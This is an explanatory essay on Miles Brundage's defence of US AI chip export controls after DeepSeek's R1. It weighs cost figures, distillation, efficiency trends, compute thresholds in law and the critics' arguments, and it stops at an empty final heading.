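# Miles Brundage on US chip export controls after DeepSeek

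## What did DeepSeek release, and what did Brundage say about chip controls?

US export controls on AI chips either forbid the sale of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them to China, or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. The controls target compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most compute comes from specialised chips called GPUs (graphics processing units), and the American company Nvidia designs the leading ones.

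On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as good at step-by-step reasoning as the best that OpenAI then sold. DeepSeek built it with far less compute than American companies were using. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI three months earlier, disagreed with the many commentators who concluded that US chip export controls had failed. He thought the controls were imperfect and would never give the United States a monopoly on advanced AI, but were worth keeping and enforcing better.

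### Brundage's career

Brundage earned a doctorate at Arizona State University, worked at the US Department of Energy, and was a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford before spending six years at OpenAI. Brundage was first a research scientist on OpenAI's policy team, then Head of Policy Research, and then Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The adviser's job was to tell OpenAI's executives and board how prepared the company and the world were for it. Brundage's teams also published on compute governance, which means using access to chips, or knowledge of who has them, to steer or check AI development.

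In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, a post from October 2024, Brundage gave three main reasons for leaving: more freedom to publish, more independence from a company with money at stake in AI policy, and a sense of having done much of the job. Much of Brundage's later argument about DeepSeek was already in this post, and R1 gave Brundage an occasion to press it. Brundage complained in the post that the office overseeing chip exports was badly short of staff and money, and predicted that China would build very sophisticated AI even if Western countries stayed well ahead.

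In 2025 Brundage cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, and he is its executive director. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that tries to make outside audits of the leading AI developers effective and universal. AVERI launched publicly on 15 January 2026, and Fortune covered the launch in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Brundage is also a fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP) and an adviser to the research organisations RAND and Epoch AI, according to IFP's biography, *Miles Brundage*.

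### The controls up to January 2025

The rules that mattered for DeepSeek, dated 7 October 2022, restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both total processing power and interconnect speed. Interconnect speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI policy centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, drew on conversations with officials to reconstruct what the government had expected. His account appears in *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025), written testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives. Officials thought the rules would shut China out of Nvidia's A100 and the coming H100 and leave it with the V100, a chip from 2017. They also assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that stayed under one of the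 thresholds.

Nvidia builds its chips with spare capacity and with fuses that it can blow after manufacture, normally to work around defects. It blew fuses on finished A100s to cut their interconnect speed to a legal level without reducing their processing power, so it did not need a new design. The modified A100 became the A800, and the H800 was the equivalent version of the H100.

Officials told Allen that the administration understood the problem internally by December 2022, while a commentary in The Wire China dates this to November. BIS did not close the gap until October 2023, when it changed the thresholds to cover the A800, the H800 and comparable chips from other makers. Nvidia sold more than $9 billion worth of goods to China in the twelve months to the end of that October. Allen has no breakdown by chip but believes the sales included a very large number of A800s and H800s. After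 the revision, Chinese buyers had to settle for the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's computational performance, according to the Wire China commentary.

*Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (Sheehan and Winter-Levy, 2025), an interview with two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, reports that DeepSeek bought most of its training chips while the sale was still legal. DeepSeek's models are therefore evidence mainly about the leaky rules of 2022, and much less about what a Chinese company could do under the rules of 2023.

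A week before R1 came out, on 13 January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader measure, the AI diffusion rule. Allen went through it the same day in CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a podcast. The rule sorted the world into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close partners could buy as many chips as they liked.
- Countries under a US arms embargo, China and Russia among them, could buy none.
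- Every other country could buy the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, or 100,000 if it signed an agreement to separate its AI sector from China's.

Trusted cloud companies could build beyond those caps if they accepted security requirements and kept at least half of their AI computing capacity in the United States. Allen thought the rule was meant to stop smugglers from moving chips into China through third countries and to keep most of the world's new data centres in places the US government trusted. The rule was to take effect within months unless the incoming Trump administration blocked it.

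### V3 and the $5.576 million

The cost figure that made DeepSeek famous belongs to V3, the general-purpose model it released in December 2024 and later used as the base for R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, that uses only 37 billion of them on any one token (a word or piece of a word). In this "mixture of experts" design, a router sends each token to a few small sub-networks and leaves the rest idle. The engineers also did much of the arithmetic in a less demanding eight-bit number format, compressed what the model has to keep in memory as it writes, and scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while they were calculating. All of these are efficiency gains, methods that reach the same performance with less compute. The scheduling was especially useful on the H800 because slow data exchange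 was the only limitation Nvidia had imposed on that chip.

The cost itself is simple arithmetic. Training on each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens. It then spent 119,000 hours on teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 on post-training, the last stage, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant:

14.8 × 180,000 + 119,000 + 5,000 = 2,788,000 GPU-hours

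2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

The $2 figure is an assumed hourly rent for an H800. On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, the main stage would have lasted about 54 days, which fits the company's statement that it took less than two months.

A fair comparison is between final training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's with that of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that performed no better. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as DeepSeek, and its H100s were better chips than DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek's numbers are right, it did train V3 more efficiently.

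The figure does not show that DeepSeek built a leading model for under $6 million, because, as its engineers wrote, it leaves out earlier research and test runs. Winter-Levy added that it also leaves out the data centres, the purchase of the chips and the salaries of a large technical team. Allen cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a consultancy relying on anonymous industry sources, that DeepSeek and its parent, the trading firm High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on GPU servers. That is nearly 300 times the $5.576 million figure, but it covers their whole stock of chips, and V3 needed only 2,048 of them for two months. Allen slightly understates what the $5.576 million covers when he describes it as the cost of the main training stage alone, because DeepSeek's table also includes the two short stages after it.

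The figure also omits the cost of turning V3 into R1. DeepSeek put that cost at about $294,000, again calculated as GPU rent, in its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. Adding it brings the total to about $5.9 million. The larger omissions are the costs of experiments, staff and hardware.

Some people doubted that DeepSeek had used only H800s. Allen pointed out that DeepSeek would have had a motive to hide any H100s it owned, because selling them to Chinese companies was illegal. Some Chinese media reported that it had trained R1 on H100s. But many of V3's engineering tricks make most sense on chips with slow interconnects, such as the H800. Researchers at the University of Virginia, in *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), could not confirm which chips DeepSeek had used but calculated that its methods would give the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek's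 account is plausible for V3, but it remains unclear what other chips the company had in its data centres.

### R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem step by step in a long "chain of thought" before it answers. OpenAI introduced the approach in September 2024 with its o1 model. Reasoning models need more compute for inference (running a trained model to produce answers) because they write much more text for each answer.

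DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning. The model repeatedly attempted mathematics and coding problems, received a reward for each success, and over time picked up habits such as breaking a problem into parts and checking its work. For a variant, R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual first step of training the model to imitate human examples. DeepSeek's paper, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On DeepSeek's r1*, reports that R1-Zero still learned to spend more time on a problem and to reconsider its first approach. None of this surprised Brundage, who had inside knowledge of o1 and had spent months telling people that it was basically just reinforcement learning.

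A week after R1's release, Ball (2025) noted in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* that it was the first model to match o1 publicly, ahead of anything from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. According to Sheehan, DeepSeek had finished an early version within a couple of months of o1's appearance. But OpenAI already had a much stronger successor to o1, called o3, which it had announced in December but not yet released.

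DeepSeek also let anyone download R1 for free, along with small versions it had made by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some of the small versions could run on a few desktop computers.

### The market and the verdict on the controls

For a week, the news spread mostly among people who follow AI. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and that day Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in market value. Investors reasoned that if a leading model needed so few chips, Nvidia would sell fewer of them. Sheehan pointed out that cheaper AI might instead raise total demand for chips. Allen wrote that Nvidia's share price had mostly recovered by March.

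The same reasoning led some to conclude that the controls had failed to restrain China. John Villasenor went further in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), arguing that the controls might be speeding China up because scarcity was forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Allen found some merit in the claim of failure, given the H800 gap, but rejected the further conclusion that advanced AI no longer needs large numbers of the best chips.

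### Brundage's position and its four sources

Brundage accepted that the controls had pushed DeepSeek to become efficient sooner, but said they had still slowed China's ability to scale up AI, and that DeepSeek would plainly have liked more chips. Imperfect, Brundage said, "is not the same as counterproductive", and critics who pointed to the policy's flaws had not shown that the United States would do better without it. Brundage argued that Washington should keep the controls, update them quickly and give BIS the money and expertise to enforce them. But Washington should not expect the controls to stop China, which had enough skilled engineers and chips to build very powerful systems, and would have to learn to coexist with another AI power. Brundage gave no estimate of how much the controls had slowed China, although the case for keeping them depends most on that claim.

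Brundage's position comes from four texts, produced over eight months for different purposes. The earliest is *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (2025), a conversation with Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk newsletter and podcast. They recorded it on 24 January, and Schneider published the transcript the next day, before Nvidia's shares fell. Brundage was responding off the cuff to op-eds and online commentary, and he worried that Nvidia would use the DeepSeek story to get the export controls relaxed.

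Brundage put the argument in writing a few days later in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*. The essay refers to President Trump's remark of 27 January that DeepSeek was a wake-up call, so it dates from the very end of January at the earliest. Brundage had pitched it to several newspapers as an op-ed, then posted it on a personal newsletter with a note that some of its claims needed more evidence. Brundage was firmer in one respect than in the interview, now calling for tighter controls rather than the same general direction with some corrections.

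The third text, *America First Meets Safety First*, is an opinion article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, dated 23 April 2025. In it, Brundage and Werner (2025) urged the Trump administration to seek an agreement with China on AI safety. They judged that the controls had slowed China "on net" but were "only postponing the inevitable". They also raised the problem of how rivals could verify that each keeps to an agreement, and suggested tracking the use of compute.

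"Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster" is Brundage's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection that RAND published on 24 September 2025. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers from experts with differing views and printed them largely as submitted. The chapter is a footnoted policy argument with no new data. Brundage warns of a race in which companies and countries cut corners on safety, and he discusses export controls mainly as a possible way to get countries to cooperate on safety. A country would get access to advanced chips if it met common safety standards and let others check that it did.

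## If DeepSeek needed fewer chips, why would chips still matter?

Brundage thought that an efficient lab would be stronger with more chips, and that DeepSeek's efficiency gains would also help rivals that had more chips. He made most of this argument in the January interview and added to it in the essay a few days later.

### The reversal test

Brundage argued that if having fewer chips made a lab better, as the critics' logic implied, the United States ought to take chips away from its own companies. Brundage told Schneider that DeepSeek itself would not choose to work with half or a tenth of the chips it had. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary first published in The Wire China, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim similarly argued that if scarcity produced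 better AI, startups with little compute would lead the field instead of the companies that had spent more than $500 million on chips.

This is a good answer to the claim that a chip shortage helps a lab. It is a weaker answer to the claim that scarcity pushed DeepSeek to find efficient methods sooner, which Brundage accepted, because a company can want more chips and still owe some of its skill to having had few. The test also doesn't show how much the missing chips would help, which depends on what a lab would do with them.

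### What a lab does with more chips

Brundage saw R1 as an early step in a new method. He compared the first reasoning models to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that could translate and summarise a little, but not reliably. R1 and o1 were the first reasoning models that worked, and nobody had yet scaled the method up fully. R1's low cost was therefore little evidence of what the best reasoning models would eventually need. Brundage doubted that DeepSeek could move from a model like o1 to one like o3 as quickly as OpenAI had, because OpenAI had far more chips.

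He said extra compute could be used for more training, more experiments, more attempts at each problem, and groups of AI agents that correct one another, debate and vote on an answer. Labs spend more on experiments than the published cost of a training run suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), experiments account for most of AI labs' spending on compute. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese labs that can learn from other companies' published work, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

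Reasoning models also need a lot of compute whenever people use them. Brundage thought this was probably why DeepSeek had trouble serving the millions of people who tried its app after R1 came out. Leading companies have since kept buying large amounts of compute despite the efficiency gains. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose from $433 million in 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

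### Many copies of one model

Brundage then argued that chips would still matter even if distillation worked perfectly and both countries had the same superintelligent model, already shrunk to the smallest size that preserves its intelligence. The country with more chips could run more copies of the model. It could use them to work on cyber capabilities, homework and cancer at the same time, or to make thousands of attempts at one hard problem and keep the best.

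Brundage compared such a model to Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Even if nobody could be smarter than them, people would still want more of them, and would rather have an hour of Einstein's time than a minute. Brundage concluded that export controls would remain critically important even in this extreme case.

The comparison works best for jobs that divide easily, such as serving customers or searching software for flaws. On a single problem, the thousandth attempt will usually add less than the tenth. The number of copies also matters less where one is enough to do serious harm. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can then run on a cluster of only a few. More copies can give a country more economic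 and military power, but a shortage of chips will not necessarily prevent a rival from having a dangerous model.

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Brundage. Lab A has 100,000 chips and lab B has 10,000. Someone finds a method that gets five times as much out of every chip. The table shows each lab's compute as the number of chips that would do the same work with the old method.

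| | Lab A | Lab B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Both labs adopt it | 500,000 | 50,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Only B has it | 100,000 | 50,000 | 2 to 1 |

If both labs adopt the method, A keeps its tenfold lead. But a capability that once took 10,000 chips now takes 2,000, so B can reach it with a fifth of its chips, and a lab with only 2,000 chips can reach it for the first time. Export controls can therefore preserve a relative lead even as they become less able to keep other labs from reaching any fixed capability. If only B has the method, A's relative lead shrinks too.

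*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of greater compute efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which lets the biggest spenders move further ahead.

Brundage had been thinking along these lines before DeepSeek became famous. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which he wrote with eighteen co-authors while at OpenAI, concluded that the damage from efficiency gains depends largely on whether relative or absolute capabilities matter more. In his essay on R1, Brundage wrote that during his years at OpenAI, other companies matched each of its advances within months or a few years, usually for much less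 money. The companies with the most compute, he wrote, then used the savings in their next training runs.

### Who gets the efficiency gains

Brundage's argument that leading labs also benefit from their followers' savings assumes that the leaders can copy the followers' methods. American labs could copy DeepSeek because it published its methods. Epoch AI points out that ideas spread in both directions, through published papers and researchers who change jobs. But copying takes time, and even a lab that understood a rival's new method immediately might need three months for a new training run, while the rival kept improving.

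Leading labs now publish less than they used to. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. If lab A kept a fivefold gain to itself, its lead in the example would grow to 50 to 1. The reverse could happen if Chinese labs became secretive, and Brundage doubted that DeepSeek would keep its promise to release everything openly.

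Some methods also help large labs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in very small training runs, but 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. With a method like that, A's lead could grow even if B adopted it too. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the 2025 paper extrapolated from only small experiments, across five orders of magnitude, to reach the scale of modern models.

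Distillation is a bigger problem for Brundage's argument because it mainly helps the follower, since A has no stronger model to learn from. Chip controls do not prevent distillation because B needs access only to the answers A's model gives. Brundage told Schneider that it was unclear how well distillation would work in the long run, and he expected companies to adapt.

By April 2026 there was more evidence, though Epoch AI called it patchy. It guessed, with little confidence, that distillation could cut a follower's compute needs several times over, but probably not tenfold. A fivefold saving would leave A with the two-to-one lead in the table's last row. Distilled versions of R1 show that the method has limits. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The leader can also withhold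 its best models or sell them only to selected customers.

Epoch AI concluded that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not make up the whole difference by combining innovation, copying and distillation, but did not rule it out. This supports Brundage's view, though he advises Epoch AI and the analysis's author stressed how limited the evidence was.

### Diminishing returns

In April, Brundage and Werner conceded that ten times the compute gives much less than ten times the performance, which Brundage had not mentioned in the January interview. They took this as a further reason to expect that China would get very powerful AI, since the United States could not count on scaling forever. Diminishing returns also make the compute lead that the controls protect less valuable.

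Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, used a standard formula to work out how much less valuable. It relates a model's loss L, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to its training compute C:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute cannot reduce the loss below 1.7. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss above 1.7 by 10^(−0.155), or about 0.7, so it removes only about 30% of that loss. The researchers compared a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold every year. Better chips and methods help both. The gap between their models grows for a few years and then shrinks towards zero as both models' losses approach 1.7.

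The formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues were unsure whether their conclusion would hold for reinforcement learning, the method behind R1. A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues qualified the conclusion further in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They proved that the gap always closes on a score with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On measures without a maximum, the leader can stay ahead forever. In their example, two software engineers use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so a cheap model eventually serves almost as well as an expensive one. The other wants the agent to finish the longest possible task unaided, and keeps benefiting from more compute.

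Rivalry between countries has elements of both. A lead in compute may soon stop mattering for office work that many models can already do well, but a small advantage may decide a contest such as a cyberattack. Pilz and colleagues made this point about zero-sum competition generally, with examples including trading and lawsuits. They also noted that developers with more compute can run more or faster copies of their models even after the models stop improving, a point similar to Brundage's about Einstein.

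### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

According to RAND, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months over twelve years. That makes about eighteen halvings, or a roughly 262,000-fold reduction. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the same halving time for language models since 2012, equivalent to a roughly threefold efficiency gain each year.

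Some later estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the data are averaged. Epoch AI's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, which includes the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Without those effects, its researchers put the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 forum post.

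These studies do not all measure the same thing. The older threefold figure covers only the main stage of training, while the estimates from MIRI and Epoch AI include post-training, where reasoning models make much of their progress. The faster rates may also partly reflect what followers gained by distilling leaders' models. The data are thin, and Epoch AI's author mentions a criticism that one of his earlier estimates may be up to nine times too high.

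The choice of rate makes a large difference to the worked example. If progress is steady, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls as follows:

| Gain per year | Time to fall to a fifth | Time to fall to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 19 months | 27 months |
| 10-fold | 8 months | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 7 months |

The last column is also how long lab B would take to match what A can do today if B had a tenth of A's chips and got no new ones. Faster progress shortens A's lead in time even if A still has ten times as many chips. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, although Chinese labs have also been adding chips and distilling American models.

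### Compute thresholds in rules

Falling compute needs create a problem for laws that regulate models based on how much compute was used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, so R1 would fall below the threshold and o1 above it, even though the two models have similar ability.

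A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take less than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. Meanwhile, as Sastry and colleagues pointed out, the compute used to build the best models keeps rising. The threshold can therefore still identify the developers who use the most compute, but a growing number of models with abilities that once seemed worth regulating will fall below it.

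Inference, or running the finished model, adds a further difficulty because it can replace some of the training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many times. Ansari compared the EU's act, a British code still in development, and a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. None of them attaches any duty to inference. California's law on frontier AI also uses 10²⁶ FLOP, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The total does not include compute used for inference. A state agency must review the law's definitions every year, the National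 Law Review notes.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests, as one possible fix, adding a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add checks on how people use the models. Barnett warns that to prevent dangerous training runs, governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds and monitoring smaller clusters. He writes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

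Export controls have a similar weakness because they also rely on technical thresholds. As methods improve, a chip that BIS still allows Nvidia to sell to China can do more than it could when BIS wrote the rule. That is a reason to update the rules quickly, as Brundage asked, but Chinese labs would still have the methods they already know.

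## Have the controls failed or backfired, as skeptics say?

After R1, the skeptics claimed that the controls had not stopped Chinese labs from building advanced AI, had made those labs more efficient, and had on balance hurt the United States. Brundage accepted the first two claims but denied that the controls had done more harm than good.

That denial rests on the distinction he drew in the interview with Schneider between an imperfect policy and a counterproductive one. A policy that falls short of its aim or has bad side effects is imperfect, but it is counterproductive only if the government ends up further from its aim than it would have been without the policy. Brundage was unsure whether the controls had led China to invest more in making its own chips. Even if they had, he argued, repeal would not undo the investment, and Washington would still have to decide what to do next.

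### The founder's statement and the missing op-ed

Brundage's main evidence was a remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that the company's problem was the chip ban, not money. Liang said this in an interview that ChinaTalk translated in November 2024, when few people in the West had heard of DeepSeek, so he was not taking sides in the later dispute. The remark is good evidence that the controls constrained DeepSeek, but it doesn't show how much, and a founder who wants more chips has a reason to stress the shortage.

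Heim and Huang, two AI policy researchers writing in ChinaTalk in late January 2025, also used a figure from Liang. He had said that his company needed twice the computing power for the same results, and that less efficient use of data doubled that again. Heim and Huang called this a fourfold compute disadvantage. But Liang was describing how much compute his company needed for a given result, which depends on its methods, and not how many chips it lacked, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the controls.

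On the day of the interview, Brundage also complained on X about an op-ed that took DeepSeek's small compute budget as proof that export controls don't matter. He did not name the op-ed, and it remains unidentified. The best-known skeptical articles, from Brookings and the Internet Governance Project, came out after the interview. There is also no known exchange on X between Brundage and a named critic. The skeptics discussed here were not answering Brundage, and many of the replies to them come from other supporters of the controls.

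### Did scarcity speed China up?

Writing for Brookings in January 2025, John Villasenor made the fullest case that the controls backfired. He argued that scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient, while labs with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them well. He thought China would inevitably learn to make its own leading chips, and would then have abundant compute as well as the efficient algorithms developed during the shortage. He wanted the United States to stay ahead through domestic investment and light regulation.

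Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment also thought that DeepSeek's efficiency probably resulted from the controls. Heim and Huang were less sure that DeepSeek had been short of chips when it developed its methods. It had run Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s, reportedly kept another of 50,000 H800s, and could rent more chips from Chinese and foreign cloud companies because the controls did not cover renting. They suggested that a lab may need many chips to work out, by trial and error, how to manage with few.

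Even if scarcity drove the innovation, the controls sped China up only if its labs gained more from the pressure than they lost by having fewer chips. Villasenor described the gain but did not estimate the loss. American labs could also copy the methods DeepSeek published.

Villasenor's prediction about Chinese chips has more support. In April 2025 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, announced Pangu Ultra, a large model it had trained on its own Ascend chips. Kahn (2025), in *Trump's restrictions on Nvidia's China sales may not be enough*, wrote that the model did decently on English, coding and mathematics tests but trailed the latest American models and DeepSeek's. He put the Ascend chips about 20% behind Nvidia's H100 and at least 66% behind its newer Blackwell chips.

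The number of chips matters as much as their quality. RAND pointed out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) for Huawei, so Huawei's supply overstated what China could make alone. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire argued that Huawei could not catch up with Nvidia and that there were signs the controls were working. McGuire had worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, so he was judging a policy of the administration he had served.

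### A late start, stockpiles and smuggling

Heim and Huang thought it was too early to call the controls a failure because effective limits began only in October 2023, when BIS closed the H800 gap. Companies can also keep using the chips they already own after a ban. In January 2025 Chinese companies were still running data centres with tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions, while American companies were building centres with hundreds of thousands. The controls would be tested when the Chinese centres needed upgrading or expanding. Heim and Huang expected the controls to affect the industry as a whole more than any single training run, since AI companies typically use 60–80% of their compute to serve models to customers.

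That was a fair answer in January 2025. It is less useful now, because the October 2023 rule is more than three years old and supporters could explain away any Chinese success by citing the delay.

Chinese companies also got around the rules. Allen told the House committee about H100 smuggling deals worth more than $100 million and weak enforcement by BIS. The law firm Steptoe lists other methods: setting up subsidiaries to avoid licensing limits, buying through third countries, rerouting orders meant for data centres elsewhere, and stockpiling before a new rule takes effect.

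Supporters and skeptics drew opposite conclusions from this. Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, said that DeepSeek could not have trained its model without black-market chips and the weaker ones that Nvidia could legally sell until 2023. The Internet Governance Project, a policy research group, objected that he was responding to a failed policy by asking for more of it. Smuggling is evidence of poor enforcement, but it also shows that Chinese buyers wanted Nvidia's chips enough to break the law for them. It does not show that the controls had no effect, because China might have bought more chips without them.

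### The proposal to free inference chips

Chamath Palihapitiya, an American venture capitalist who disclosed a conflict of interest, proposed that the United States lift its controls on inference chips and quickly supply its allies and the Middle East. Lifting the controls is attractive if these chips are of little use for training, because American companies could then sell them to China without helping it build stronger models.

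In reply, Mowshowitz argued that inference and training compute are partly interchangeable, and that demand for inference would be enormous anyway. Heim and Huang's account of the H20, the chip that Nvidia could still sell to China, explains why the two kinds of compute overlap. Reinforcement learning and the production of synthetic training data both require a lab to run a model over and over, so selling inference chips also helps the buyer train reasoning models. Running a model this way depends more on a chip's memory than on its speed at arithmetic, and the H20 had good memory. According to Kahn, the H20 was slower than the H100 at training but faster at inference, and Chinese companies had trained competitive models on it.

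### Has the United States paid too much?

Other critics care less about whether the controls slow China than about the harm they cause. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank in Washington, agreed that the United States should keep advanced AI from the Chinese military, but called shutting American companies out of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease".

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from mid-2025, has the longest list of harms. It estimates the disruption to Nvidia, its suppliers and chipmaking equipment makers at hundreds of billions of dollars, and predicts that smaller research budgets will hurt these companies for a decade. China has retaliated with bans on critical minerals and rare earths. If Beijing thought that American companies were close to artificial general intelligence with chips made in Taiwan, it might move against the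 island when it otherwise would not. The essay also argues that the benefits will come too late, because some supporters admit that the controls may need ten years to produce a clear American advantage, and China's chip industry will have advanced greatly by then.

The essay includes no calculation for its figure of hundreds of billions, and Nvidia, at least, has not run short of money. By the end of 2025 it had become the first company worth $5 trillion, according to PBS. But Nvidia's success does not answer the concerns about the equipment makers or the risk of war. Brundage took that risk seriously too. In April 2025 he and Werner listed faster plans to invade Taiwan among the ways China might react if it saw American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule.

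In the same article, Brundage and Werner judged that the controls had slowed China "on net", weighing the lost compute against the gain in efficiency but not counting lost sales, retaliation or the danger of war. Someone could accept that judgment and still think, as the Cairo Review does, that the policy's harms outweigh its benefits. To rule that out, Brundage would have to show that the time gained is worth the harm. He acknowledged "negative side effects" in the January interview but did not weigh them there or in the April article.

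The Internet Governance Project rejected the aim of a national lead in AI, and data on chips cannot settle whether such a lead is worth having. The project called DeepSeek the "clearest, most unambiguous failure" of a policy that had earlier slowed Huawei's growth only temporarily. It argued that AI competition is between companies rather than countries, that there is no finish line, and that American users gain from a good open model wherever it comes from. Brundage thought the United States clearly benefits from having a stronger AI sector than China's, through military uses, economic growth and faster innovation, though he also wanted to leave room for China's economy and for beneficial uses of AI there.

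*Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), a letter from the Washington security think tank CNAS, answered the charge of failure by saying that the policy was always meant as a "strategic speed bump" and never as a brick wall. But the officials who wrote the 2022 rules had expected to leave China with a chip from 2017, which is closer to blocking its progress than slowing it.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

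Brundage had worried that Nvidia would use DeepSeek to get the controls relaxed, but the Trump administration first tightened them. In April 2025 it restricted sales of the H20, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge for the lost business. The ban seems to have surprised Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had attended a million-dollar-a-head dinner with Trump a week earlier, and its sales teams had not warned Chinese customers. In May the administration withdrew Biden's AI diffusion rule.

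By August the administration had also dropped the H20 ban. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Huang, who argued that the United States was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if it had none. In *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again*, Hashim (2025) criticised the administration for giving China access to chips in exchange for a $2 billion payoff.

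Brundage was right that Nvidia would push for looser rules, and Nvidia succeeded. But Trump was reportedly persuaded by an argument about dependence on American chips, which had little to do with DeepSeek's efficiency. CNAS wrote that the H20 controls seemed to have been working until the reversal. Four months is too short to tell whether they were, for the same reason that January 2025 was too early to declare the whole policy a failure.

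### The H200 and Beijing's refusal

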